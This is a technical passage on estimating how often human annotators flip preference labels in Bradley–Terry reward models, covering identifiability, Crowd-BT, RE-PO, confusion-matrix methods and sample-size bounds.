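Suppose the flip rate ε is 0.1 and three items have true margins of 2 (A over B), 2 (B over C) and 4 (A over C). The probability q that a label favours the better item is then 80.5% for the first two pairs and 88.6% for the third, so the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. If no labels were flipped, the log-odds would equal the margins, and the first two would add up to the third. Here they add up to 2.83 instead of 2.05, which is impossible under any set of Bradley–Terry scores without flips.

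The size of the mismatch also determines ε. For any trial rate, the implied margin is log[(q−ε)/(1−ε−q)], and only one rate makes the margins add up:

| Trial flip rate | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of the steps minus A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 3.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
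| 0.11 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 5.17 | −0.98 |

If the true margins shrink to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 and the flip rate stays at 10%, the log-odds become 0.160, 0.160 and 0.318, and the mismatch is about 0.001. That still determines ε in principle, but it is too small to detect in practice. Getting a mismatch of twice its standard error takes about 150 labels per pair with the larger margins and about 37 million with the smaller ones. When margins are small, the mismatch shrinks with their cube, so halving every margin multiplies the number of labels needed by about 64.

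### Lopsided pairs carry the information

Trying to imitate flips by shrinking the reward illustrates the same point. The table compares a model with a 10% flip rate to a flip-free model whose margins are all a quarter smaller.

| True margin | Labels for the better output, 10% flips | Same, no flips and margins × 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 81.8% |
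| 4 | 88.6% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

Up to a margin of 2, the columns differ by little more than a percentage point. At a margin of 8, they differ by almost ten points, and the share of contrary labels under the flip model is nearly equal to ε.

The same problem arises with ordinary yes-or-no data. In *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016) point out that the logistic curve is close to linear where the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which for comparisons means margins between −2.2 and 2.2. Misclassification turns one nearly straight line into another, so only cases in the tails can separate the error rates from the coefficients. They simulated datasets of 300 cases with error rates of 10% in one direction and 30% in the other. Fits that used only the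 error-prone labels often failed to converge, and some of the estimated error rates were below zero or above one. Those fits had to estimate two error rates, which is harder than estimating one, and did not constrain the estimates to lie between zero and one.

Their remedy was to learn the true response for 60 of the 300 cases, estimate the error rates from those, and treat the rates as known for the rest. This is harder to do with preferences, because the true response would be the choice the annotator meant to make, and an expert's opinion about which answer is better doesn't reveal that.

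Estimating ε from lopsided pairs also assumes that close pairs have the same flip rate. This can't be checked from the labels, because on close pairs a higher flip rate looks the same as a smaller reward scale. Luo and colleagues drop the assumption and allow flips in any set of comparisons. In their analysis, lopsided pairs still determine the direction of a linear reward (the relative weights of its features). Its overall scale depends on the close pairs, and if a constant fraction of those are flipped, every estimate of the scale is biased.

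### What ties the margins together

Whether margins constrain one another depends on which pairs people compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, in which items are points and compared pairs are lines between them. For a plain Bradley–Terry model, it's enough that the graph is connected and that some convention fixes the zero point of the scores. With an unknown flip rate ε, the graph must also contain a loop. If people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, each margin is free to take any value, so the two observed probabilities fit every sufficiently small ε.

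Reward-modelling datasets have few loops, because most responses appear in a single comparison. The constraint has to come from the reward model, which computes scores from features that many responses share. In the simplest case the reward has one feature with weight θ, and the outputs in a pair differ by x units of it. The flip mixture then gives

2q − 1 = (1−2ε) tanh(θx/2).

Two different non-zero sizes of x are enough to recover both ε and θ if θ isn't zero and ε is below 1/2. The ratio of the two tanh terms depends only on θ and moves in only one direction as θ grows, so only one value of θ matches the data.

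*On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for a logistic regression with an intercept and separate error rates in the two directions. With one explanatory variable, the model is identifiable exactly when the variable takes at least four distinct values and has a non-zero coefficient. Without misclassification, two values would be enough. More variables can make up for fewer values. For example, three yes-or-no variables are enough if all three have non-zero coefficients and every combination of them occurs.

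Checking that the data supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns can't safely replace such conditions. Duan and colleagues discuss an earlier study of human papillomavirus infection with three yes-or-no risk factors. The data supplied seven independent numbers for six unknowns, but the researchers still reported that the model was not identifiable. By the theorem, the model is not identifiable whenever one of the three coefficients is zero. A reward model has the equivalent problem when its reward doesn't predict the labels, because contrary labels then look the same whether people flipped their choices or never had a preference.

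A neural network weakens the constraint further, because it has some freedom to set each pair's margin separately. With complete freedom and one label per pair, the best fit would give every recorded choice an infinite margin and put ε at zero, whatever the true rate. Real networks don't reach this extreme, but they still bias the estimate of ε downward. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* notes that scoring on the training comparisons understates the flip rate, so it reports rates from comparisons not used to train the reward model.

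### The mirror solution

Even unlimited data with many lopsided pairs can't distinguish a good reward with a few flipped labels from the opposite reward with nearly all labels flipped. Only the assumption that ε is below 1/2 rules out the second explanation.

The same symmetry holds when each annotator has a separate flip rate, except that all the rates have to change together. Rates of 5%, 10% and 80% under one reward become 95%, 90% and 20% under its negative. Requiring every rate to be below 1/2 would rule out one of the two, but it would also exclude an annotator who has misread the scale and consistently picks the worse answer. A weaker requirement is that most annotators are right more often than not. A few pairs with an undisputed winner would also show which of the two rewards has the correct sign.

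Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe a flip model with one reliability per annotator as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with reward r and one with reward −r. This mixture is very restricted. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) treats the general case, in which two types of people have unrelated scores for the same items. Three items give only three pair probabilities, but two unrelated sets of scores have four unknowns, not counting the proportion of each type. A model with a shared flip rate has only three unknowns, the rate and two margins, which is why the three-item example could be solved.

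### Flip probabilities and signed scaling

A closely related model has an identifiability theorem of its own. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study reward learning from several experts and give expert k a trust parameter α that multiplies the margin:

probability of preferring the first output = σ(α_k Δ).

A positive α means that the expert agrees with the reward, zero means random answers, and a negative α means systematic reversal. The theorem requires that the comparisons made by experts with non-zero trust link all the items into one connected graph. The experts must also be linked to one another, where a link means that both judged the same pair and that its two items differ in reward. The labels then determine the reward up to R′ = aR + b and the trusts up to α′ = α/a, for some non-zero a and any b. Setting the largest trust to 1 in absolute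 value leaves only the constant b, which affects no comparison, and the sign of a, which gives the mirror solution again.

The proof relies on the logistic function being one-to-one, which means each expert's labels on a pair determine the product α_k Δ. When two experts share a pair, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their trust values. Chains of shared pairs then give the ratios for all the experts.

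This theorem concerns the scaling of margins, not a flip probability, and the two differ on lopsided pairs. An expert with α = 0.5 gives contrary labels 12% of the time at a margin of 4 and 1.8% at a margin of 8, and the share keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows. With a 10% flip rate, the share never falls below 10%. Under signed scaling, comparisons also can't reveal the reward's absolute scale, because doubling all scores and halving all trusts leaves every label probability unchanged. In the flip mixture, changing the flip rate can only approximately offset a change in scale, and the approximation fails on lopsided pairs.

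Part of the proof carries over. Under the flip mixture, 2q − 1 equals (1−2ε_k) tanh(Δ/2), which is again a product of one term for the annotator and one for the pair. Suppose one annotator favours the better answer in 86% of labels on a group of similar pairs, and another does so in 68%. Their values of 2q − 1 are 0.72 and 0.36, so the second annotator's 1−2ε is half the first's. If both flip rates are below 1/2, the first annotator's is between 0 and 14% and the second's is between 25% and 32%. Labels on shared pairs can therefore show how much more reliable one annotator is than another well before there is enough evidence to determine either flip rate.

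The sign, by contrast, depends on where training starts and whether most experts are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues simulated this with 200 runs per setting. With three reliable experts and one adversary, who systematically preferred the worse option, training reached the correct sign in every run if all margins started at zero, but in only 36% of runs if they started at large random values. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, starting from zero gave the wrong sign every time. Starting from zero weights every expert equally in the first step, so the majority determines the sign. The theorem doesn't cover these simulations, because each expert judged separate pairs and only the shared reward function connected them.

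### The shape of the curve

All of this assumes a logistic link function, which turns a margin into a probability. ε measures how far the labels depart from the link the modeller chose. A link with heavier tails, one that approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, produces more contrary labels on lopsided pairs even without flips. The Cauchy link, 1/2 + arctan(cΔ)/π, is a standard example. With c = 0.7 and no flips, it stays within about one percentage point of the logistic link with 10% flips for every margin up to 4.

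| Margin | Contrary labels, logistic link with 10% flips | Contrary labels, Cauchy link with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| 16 | 10.0% | 2.8% |

Suppose the labels for the three items from earlier, with margins 2, 2 and 4, follow this Cauchy link and none are flipped. An analyst who fits the flip mixture will still find that the margins add up at a flip rate of about 9%. Fitting a curve with lighter tails than the logistic's creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Some ranking models use the normal distribution's curve, and fitting it instead of the logistic to flip-free logistic labels for the same three items gives an estimated flip rate of about 1%.

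Much larger margins would distinguish a flip floor from a heavy tail, since the floor stays at 10% while the tail keeps falling. But margins are not observed, and a fit can stretch or compress them to suit whichever link it assumes. On any limited range of margins, some link will always match the flip mixture as far as the data go and rise to 1 only beyond them. Annotators of mixed ability can produce such a curve by themselves. If most judge reliably and a few can barely tell the answers apart, the average of their logistic curves has heavier tails than a single logistic. An estimate of ε is therefore best read as the rate of contrary labels on lopsided pairs that the chosen curve leaves unexplained, whether they come from misclicks or other causes.

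### The limit on spotting individual flips

Knowing the flip rate exactly, and every margin as well, still wouldn't tell anyone which labels are flipped. Luo and colleagues work out the limit for a single label when the margin is known and a flip is as likely as not. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the margin and faithful if it agrees. A faithful label contradicts the margin with probability σ(−|Δ|), and a flipped label agrees with it with the same probability, so no method can have an error rate below

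1 / (1 + e^|Δ|).

The limit is 27% at a margin of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4. For links other than the logistic, the limit also equals the chance of a contrary label when there are no flips.

Assuming even odds that a label is flipped is pessimistic. If only 5% of labels are flipped, calling every label faithful is wrong 5% of the time, and no rule does better on pairs with margins below 2.94. The most accurate detector therefore flags nothing on those pairs and misses every flip. Above 2.94, flagging labels that contradict the margin is more accurate, and the error rate is again 1/(1 + e^|Δ|).

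Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than finding most of them. With n comparisons, the expected number of mistakes is at most about n·e^(−|Δ|), where |Δ| is the smallest margin, so that margin has to grow a little faster than log n for the chance of finding every flip to approach one. For 20,000 comparisons log n is 9.9, and for a million it is 13.8. Luo and colleagues prove a converse for the case where the odds of a flip are even. If a fixed share of comparisons have margins below some constant, the chance of identifying every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows. With 1,000 comparisons at a margin of 4, that chance is about one in 76 million.

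More labels on the same pair don't remove this limit when flips are independent. They improve the estimate of the margin, but once the margin is known, other people's choices carry no information about whether a particular annotator's label was flipped. Asking the same annotator again can help if the annotator has a settled preference. The limit doesn't apply to the flip rate, because the rate is an average over labels. At a known margin of 4, a few hundred labels are enough to tell a 5% flip rate from none.

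## Learning one flip rate, or one for each annotator

Choosing ε by cross-validation means training a separate reward model for every candidate value. Fitting ε as another parameter in the same run as the reward takes less compute. The update uses only the margins, which training already computes. But it compares each label with the reward model's own predictions, so the estimate of ε is unreliable if those predictions are.

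### Fitting a single rate

Let η = 1 − ε be the reliability of the labels. Its log-odds, L = log(η/(1−η)), can be any real number, so gradient descent can adjust L freely without pushing ε below 0 or above 1. The derivative of one label's log-likelihood with respect to L is

σ(m+L) − σ(L).

As before, σ(m+L) is the probability that the label is faithful given the model's scores, and σ(L) is η. A label that agrees with the model raises L, one that contradicts it lowers L, and one with m = 0 leaves L unchanged. L stops changing when the average of σ(m+L) over the dataset equals η.

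EM moves toward the same point in larger steps. It computes w = σ(m+L) for every label, sets η to the average w, refits the reward model with each label weighted by its w, and repeats.

How fast EM converges depends on the margins. Suppose every pair has a known margin of 4 and 5% of labels are flipped, so 6.6% of labels favour the worse answer. Starting from a guess of 20%, successive EM updates give 6.6%, 5.4%, 5.1% and 5.03%. If the margins are all 1, four updates only bring the estimate down to 13.5%. Near the solution, each update removes about 71% of the remaining error at a margin of 4 and about 5% at a margin of 1.

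### Why the estimate falls towards zero

In real training, the network learns the margins from the same labels used to estimate the flip rate ε. Suppose it gives every recorded label a margin of 2, including the flipped ones. Each EM update then multiplies the odds that a label is faithful by e², or 7.4. A flip-rate estimate of 10% drops to 1.5%, then 0.2%, then 0.03%, whatever the true rate is. As ε falls, the mixture loss approaches the logistic loss, and the remaining flipped labels regain their influence on training. The network then fits them sooner, which lowers ε further.

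With the margins m held fixed, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the flip rate ε, and its slope at ε = 0 is the average of e^(−m) minus 1. The best-fitting flip rate is therefore zero whenever the average of e^(−m) is 1 or less. This condition holds on the training set once the network has fitted every label, because every margin is then positive and each e^(−m) is below 1.

The same average is informative on comparisons that weren't used to train the reward model. If the margins are right, its expected value is exactly 1 with no flips and about 3.6 with 5% flips at a margin of 4. It takes about a minute to compute with a trained reward model, but a few labels that strongly contradict the model dominate the result.

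That suggests estimating ε on held-out comparisons as the most direct remedy. The developer trains the reward model on one part of the data, freezes it, and runs the update for ε on the other part. The problem is then concave in a single parameter, so there is only one best value. It is wise to refit the reward's scale at the same time, as *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* did, because an overfitted network tends to give margins that are too large on new pairs as well, and the resulting contradictions look like flips.

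Stopping early helps for a different reason. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that networks learn general patterns before they fit noisy examples. They begin with ordinary DPO updates, use the resulting margins to fit their flip model, and then alternate between the two. On a dataset where they had flipped 20% of the labels, accuracy on clean test pairs was 97% to 99% with this warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. A single pass over the data has a similar benefit. If the algorithm computes each label's margin before the network trains on that label, the estimate of ε is effectively held out during the first pass.

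A prior is weaker protection than it may seem. With a Beta(a, b) prior on η, the standard choice for a probability, the EM update becomes

η = (sum of the w's + a − 1) / (N + a + b − 2),

where N is the number of labels. A Beta(10, 2) prior acts like ten extra labels, one of them flipped. If the network has fitted all 40 labels from one annotator, this prior holds that annotator's η at 0.98 instead of 1. For a single rate over 50,000 labels, one imaginary flip makes no difference. A prior strong enough to prevent the collapse there would have to count for thousands of labels, and the developer might as well fix ε in advance.

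### From patient records to Crowd-BT

A single rate also wastes information if annotators differ. Suppose half the labels come from people who flip 5% of the time and half from people who flip 35% of the time, so the pooled flip rate is 20%. On close pairs, a label with flip rate ε gives information about the margin in proportion to (1−2ε)². This is 0.81 for the careful group and 0.09 for the careless one, an average of 0.45, but only 0.36 at the pooled rate. Knowing which group each annotator belongs to therefore helps about as much as collecting 25% more labels.

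Estimating a separate error rate for each person is a much older idea than reward models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where the true response is often unavailable. They fitted a model with an error rate for each observer using EM, which they called "slow but sure". EM alternates between using provisional true answers to estimate how often each observer errs and using those error rates to improve the answers.

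Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought this to pairwise comparisons with a model they named Crowd-BT. Annotator k has a reliability η_k, and a label from that annotator has probability

η_k σ(m) + (1−η_k) σ(−m).

Crowd-BT uses the flip mixture with ε = 1 − η_k for annotator k. It ranks a fixed list of items, so it learns a separate score for each item instead of computing scores with a network.

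Crowd-BT lets η_k take any value from 0 to 1, unlike the models that keep ε below 1/2. A spammer who answers at random has η_k = 1/2, and their labels have no effect on the fitted scores. When η_k is below 1/2, the model treats each label as evidence for the item the annotator rejected. Someone who has misread the instructions and always picks the wrong item is therefore as useful as a perfect annotator, because the model reverses every answer.

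Crowd-BT also has to keep the scores finite, since the score of an item that never loses would otherwise grow without limit. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item and give each real item one win and one loss against it, weighted by λ. For data that arrive one label at a time, they use a Bayesian version with a normal prior on each score and a Beta prior on each reliability. When a label comes in, the winner's score moves by its current variance times (σ(m+L) − σ(m)), where L is the log of the ratio of the two Beta parameters. This difference has the same form as the pull of the mixture loss.

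The likelihood has several local optima, including the mirror solution in which the reward and all the reliabilities are reversed. Chen and colleagues start with every η_k at 1, fit the scores, then fit the reliabilities, and keep alternating. The first fit is thus a plain Bradley–Terry model in which everyone has an equal vote. They simulated 100 annotators who gave 4,000 labels on 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, and measured the share of item pairs that each method ranked correctly:

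| Average reliability | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all η start at 1 | Crowd-BT, η start from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

The alternation amplifies whichever ranking the first fit favors, correct or reversed. A first fit with only 54% accuracy ended at 85%, but when most annotators were malicious, the fit settled on the reversed ranking. Scoring each annotator on just five pairs with known answers fixed this.

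An annotator's reliability is hard to estimate precisely from a few dozen labels. Chen and colleagues limited each of their real annotators to 40 judgements, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfectly reliable, though they may not have been. A person with a 5% flip rate has a 36% chance of making no flips in 20 labels. And by the condition on e^(−m), someone who agrees with the model on 19 of 20 pairs with a margin of 2 still gets an estimated flip rate of zero. If the margins are known, estimating a 5% flip rate from 40 labels gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the pairs have a margin of 4, and about 16 points when they have a margin of 1.

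*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a relative of Crowd-BT to score emotions in videos from 35,639 human judgements. Its annotators may also declare a tie, and with probability 1 − η_k annotator k guesses at random among the three outcomes instead of reversing their choice. An annotator with η_k = 0 is therefore a spammer in this version, and the model cannot represent a malicious one. The scores of some videos stay fixed at direct human ratings during the fit, which prevents the scale from drifting to absorb annotators' errors.

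### Annotators who never judge the same pair

Unlike Dawid and Skene's approach, Crowd-BT does not depend on several people answering the same question. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, which used one label for each of 4,000 different pairs, the correlation between estimated and true reliabilities was about 0.95. The ranking was also better than with the same number of labels spread over fewer pairs. But there were only 100 items, so each appeared in about 80 comparisons, and these shared items connected the annotators to one another.

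In a typical reward-modelling dataset most responses appear only once, so annotators have to be compared through a shared reward function, which gives the expected rate of disagreement for every pair. Suppose Ana judges pairs with a margin of 4 and disagrees with the reward model 6.6% of the time, while Ben judges pairs with a margin of 1 and disagrees 29.2% of the time. Both have a flip rate of 5%, although Ben disagrees more than four times as often. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts 1.8% contrary labels for Ana's pairs and 26.9% for Ben's, and the flip rate accounts for the rest.

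This works only if the function is equally accurate on both sets of pairs. If Ana judges code and Ben judges poetry, and the network is less accurate on poetry, its mistakes are attributed to Ben. Hosseini and colleagues point out that fitting one expert's labels in a shared network also changes the rewards on everyone else's pairs, but that this effect of optimisation doesn't prove that the data determine the answer.

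### RE-PO step by step

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same likelihood to language models. Its algorithm takes a batch of comparisons, each tagged with the annotator who made it, and proceeds as follows.

Each label has a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the label matches the choice the annotator would have recorded without error and 0 if it is flipped. The reliability η_k is the probability that z = 1 for a label from annotator k.

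The algorithm then computes the posterior probability that the label is correct:

w = η_k σ(m) / [η_k σ(m) + (1−η_k) σ(−m)].

Suppose the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1. For an annotator with η = 0.95, the probability that the label is right is w = 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68. For one with η = 0.6, it is w = 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 0.14. The same label is therefore probably right if it comes from the more reliable annotator and probably wrong if it comes from the less reliable one.

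Next comes the loss for the network, in which w and 1 − w weight the recorded and the reversed label:

−w log σ(m) − (1−w) log σ(−m).

This has the form of the smoothed loss, except that each label gets its own amount of smoothing, which changes during training. If w is held constant during the gradient step, the pull is w − σ(m), the same as for the mixture loss. In the example, it is 0.58 for the careful annotator's label and 0.04 for the careless one's. With η fixed, RE-PO applied to DPO is therefore ordinary gradient descent on the flip mixture likelihood, and the new part is that it learns η.

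Cao and colleagues describe a low w as reversing the direction of training, towards the reversed label. That doesn't happen for any annotator with η above 1/2 as long as the weights are up to date, because w is then always larger than σ(m). Training still favours the label the annotator gave, but only very weakly.

The last step updates the reliabilities. In full EM, η_k becomes the average w over all of annotator k's labels. Since going through the whole dataset after every step would be slow, RE-PO uses a moving average over batches:

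η_k ← (1−α) η_k + α × (average w for annotator k in this batch).

Suppose the annotator with η = 0.6 has four labels in the batch, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The weights are 0.14, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.93, and their average is 0.65. With α = 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues use, η rises from 0.6 to 0.605.

A moving average with α = 0.1 is roughly equivalent to a plain average of the last 19 batches. If an annotator typically has one label per batch, η_k depends on about 19 labels, even if that person has given hundreds. If annotators all flipped exactly 10% of the time, their estimates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.07. Some of the spread in reliabilities estimated this way is therefore noise. A smaller α or a final pass over all the labels would reduce it.

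When a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, RE-PO treats all labels as coming from one annotator and learns a single η. It also works with losses other than DPO's, because it defines the probability of a label as σ(loss of the reversed label − loss of the recorded one). For IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, the squared terms cancel in this difference, leaving a Bradley–Terry probability. The robust version of IPO is therefore the robust version of DPO with a different β.

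### What the recovery theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability update converges to the true η_k from any starting value between 0 and 1. If η_k is correct, the average posterior equals η_k by the law of total probability, so the true value is a fixed point of the update. With the reward held constant, the log-likelihood is strictly concave in η_k unless every predicted probability is 1/2, so there is no other fixed point.

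The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities equal those of the error-free preferences. The second assumption is very strong, and a good fit to the data does not establish it, because the model can only be checked against the recorded labels, which include the flips. For example, a reward model trained with the plain loss on pairs with a true margin of 4 and 5% flips settles at a margin of 2.65. Its probabilities then match the recorded labels perfectly, which leaves no contradictions unexplained, so the update wrongly estimates a flip rate of zero.

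Errors in the other direction inflate the estimate. The table shows the flip rate the update converges to when the true rate is 5% and the model's margins are off by a constant factor.

| Model's margin ÷ true margin | Estimated flip rate, true margin 4 | Estimated flip rate, true margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.4% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 22.7% |

Overconfidence hardly affects the estimated flip rate on lopsided pairs, because the model predicts almost no contrary labels there anyway. On close pairs, however, a model that is twice as confident as it should be more than quadruples the estimate. An annotator who happens to get the hard comparisons would therefore have their flip rate overestimated the most.

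Cao and colleagues call the assumption idealised and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence, but they argue that their starting models already have good preferences. This argument is weaker for DPO, because the DPO margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. At the start of training, the margin is zero for every pair, however good the language model is, so every w equals the initial η. The update gives no information about annotators until training has produced nonzero margins, and those come from the noisy labels.

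In a test with planted flips, the estimates closely followed the true rates. But the practical algorithm's results depend on its starting point, contrary to what the theorem implies. With real annotators, most of the estimated reliabilities moved closer to 1 as the initial value rose. The trained models also differed. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against reference ones, a Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% with η starting at 0.9, and about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. These are single figures without error bars, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

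### A flip rate or a scale on the margin

Instead of a flip rate for each annotator, Hosseini and colleagues use a trust value α that multiplies the margin. For close pairs, a scale of α = 1 − 2ε has the same effect as a flip rate of ε. The table compares a 10% flip rate with a scale of 0.8.

| Margin | Contrary labels, 10% flips | Contrary labels, scale 0.8 | Pull of a contrary label, 10% flips | Pull of a contrary label, scale 0.8 |
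|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 31.0% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 16.8% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 11.4% | 3.9% | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The last two columns matter most for training. Under the flip model, a contrary label on a lopsided pair loses nearly all its influence. Its influence grows towards α under the scale model, which doesn't allow for misclicks, so a contradiction at a margin of 8 must mean that the scores are badly wrong. A scale reduces the influence of all of a careless annotator's labels, but it can't single out the ones that are probably slips.

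A flip rate describes an annotator who judges well but sometimes presses the wrong button, while a low α describes one who has trouble seeing the difference between two answers and makes fewer mistakes as that difference grows. Fitting the wrong parameter gives an estimate that depends on which pairs the annotator labelled. An annotator with a 10% flip rate appears to have α = 0.78 on pairs with a margin of 1, 0.51 at a margin of 4 and 0.27 at a margin of 8. Conversely, an annotator with α = 0.5 appears to flip 23% of labels at a margin of 1 and 2% at a margin of 8.

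In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues, when one of four experts reversed a quarter or half of the answers at random, the learned scale for that expert, or trust, was near zero or mildly positive. An expert who reversed every answer got a strongly negative value. Both models can exploit consistent reversal. Plotting an annotator's contrary labels against the margin would show which model suits that annotator, depending on whether the curve levels off or keeps falling, but this takes many pairs with large margins from that person.

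### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary with the comparison instead of the annotator. They predict it with a logistic regression,

ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where h is a list of features and the weights ω are learned. The features cover the length of the two responses, their log-probability under the language model (a proxy for how hard they are to read) and their rewards. For each of these, h contains the average over the two responses and the size of the difference between them. Swapping the responses leaves every feature unchanged, so the flip model can't express a preference of its own.

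Two proven results each assume that half of the problem is solved. If the flip probabilities are right, minimising the mixture loss on noisy labels gives the same reward as minimising the ordinary loss on clean ones. If the reward is right and no feature is a combination of the others, gradient descent on the weights ω converges quickly to their true values. In practice the algorithm has to learn the reward and the flip probabilities together, and neither result covers that case.

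Using the margin itself as a feature makes the joint problem harder. A flip rate that falls from 25% on the closest pairs to 10% at a margin of 4 and 2% at a margin of 8 gives almost exactly the same label probabilities as no flips and a reward half the size. It is therefore hard to tell from the labels whether annotators are unreliable on close pairs or the reward scale is smaller. The logistic regression can also produce flip rates above 1/2, and training then pushes the reward against the label. Xu and colleagues count this as self-correction, which it is if the predicted rate is right, but otherwise the model can learn the opposite reward for, say, all long responses and treat their labels as mostly flipped. Capping ε at 1/2 would prevent this.

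This approach doesn't need annotator identities or repeated labels, so it can be used on most existing datasets. But it needs features that predict labeling mistakes, and the reward model must be good enough before the flip model starts learning from it.

### Confusion matrices from repeated labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid and Skene's approach to estimate reliability before training starts. Annotators label the first response as better, the second as better, or the two as tied. Each annotator has a 3×3 confusion matrix of the probabilities of each label given each possible true preference. This matrix can describe habits that a single flip rate misses, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult or favouring the first response.

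EM alternates between estimating the probable true preference for each comparison and estimating the matrices. Huang and colleagues then take the most probable preference as the label, drop any ties, and train with DPO. They weight each remaining pair by how much its annotators agree, with reliable annotators counting for more. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where s is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity and λ sets the steepness, so it never falls below 1/2, and an evenly split pair has at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

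The estimation doesn't involve a network, so overfitting can't drive the error rates to zero. But the method also doesn't use the content of the responses. It applies the same matrices to every pair, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator who never slips still prefers the worse answer 27% of the time at a margin of 1. Huang and colleagues say that their reliability scores account for difficulty, and the EM step reduces the penalty when the true preference is uncertain. But with enough annotators on a close pair, the majority becomes clear, and the model then counts honest minority votes as errors.

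The method also needs several annotators to label the same comparison, and each annotator must label enough comparisons to estimate six free parameters, compared with one in Crowd-BT or RE-PO. With only one label per pair, agreement between annotators cannot be measured and the matrices are not identifiable.

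## Consistency and sample-size results under random flips

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. With flipped labels, even a consistent estimator needs more comparisons to reach the accuracy that clean labels would have given. In the published theory, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1−2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, or 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%. That factor is right for close pairs, but at the same flip rate it is about 9 for a pair with a margin of 4.

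### The setting

Nearly all of these results concern linear rewards, where the score of an output is a weighted sum of d features and training learns only the d weights θ. The features could be the activations of a frozen language model just before its final layer. If x is the difference between the features of the two outputs being compared, the margin is x·θ. The theory assumes that features and weights are bounded, so no margin exceeds some M in absolute value. It also assumes that the flip rate is known and the same for every comparison.

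Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved bounds in this setting for randomised response, the privacy scheme described earlier, in which a budget of b gives a flip rate of ε = 1/(1+e^b). Two identities turn their results into statements about any known flip rate:

(e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1) = 1/(1−2ε) and 1/(e^b − 1) = ε/(1−2ε).

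They measure error as the root mean square difference between the fitted and true margins over the pairs in the dataset. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight can't be estimated from any amount of data, but errors in that weight don't affect this measure.

### Bounds for the debiased loss

The lower bound applies to every estimator and every privacy scheme with budget b that randomises labels before the developer sees them. With n comparisons, the expected squared error is at least of the order of

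d/n + d/((e^b−1)² n) = (d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1−2ε)²].

The proof constructs a large set of weight vectors that have noticeably different margins but produce almost the same distribution of labels. No estimator can reliably tell them apart, and privacy noise makes the distributions even more alike.

For the debiased loss, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound that holds with high probability. The error is at most of the order of

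(1/γ) · 1/(1−2ε) · √(d/n),

where γ = σ(M)σ(−M) is the slope of the logistic function at the largest allowed margin.

The proof first multiplies the debiased loss by 1−2ε, which simplifies the algebra without moving the minimum. The curvature of the rescaled loss in the margin is (1−2ε)σ(m)σ(−m), which is at least (1−2ε)γ. Each label contributes a gradient in the margin whose magnitude is the probability the model gives to the opposite label being recorded, so it is at most 1. At the true weights these gradients average to zero, so over n comparisons they leave a random gradient of order √(d/n). Dividing the size of this gradient by the lower bound on the curvature limits how far the minimum can be from the true weights. Flips reduce the curvature by a factor of 1−2ε but don't change the limit on each label's gradient.

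The same paper has a similar result for stochastic gradient descent that visits each comparison once, which is closer to how people train reward models. The average update on flipped labels is exactly 1−2ε times the average update on clean ones. This result requires the features to vary in every direction.

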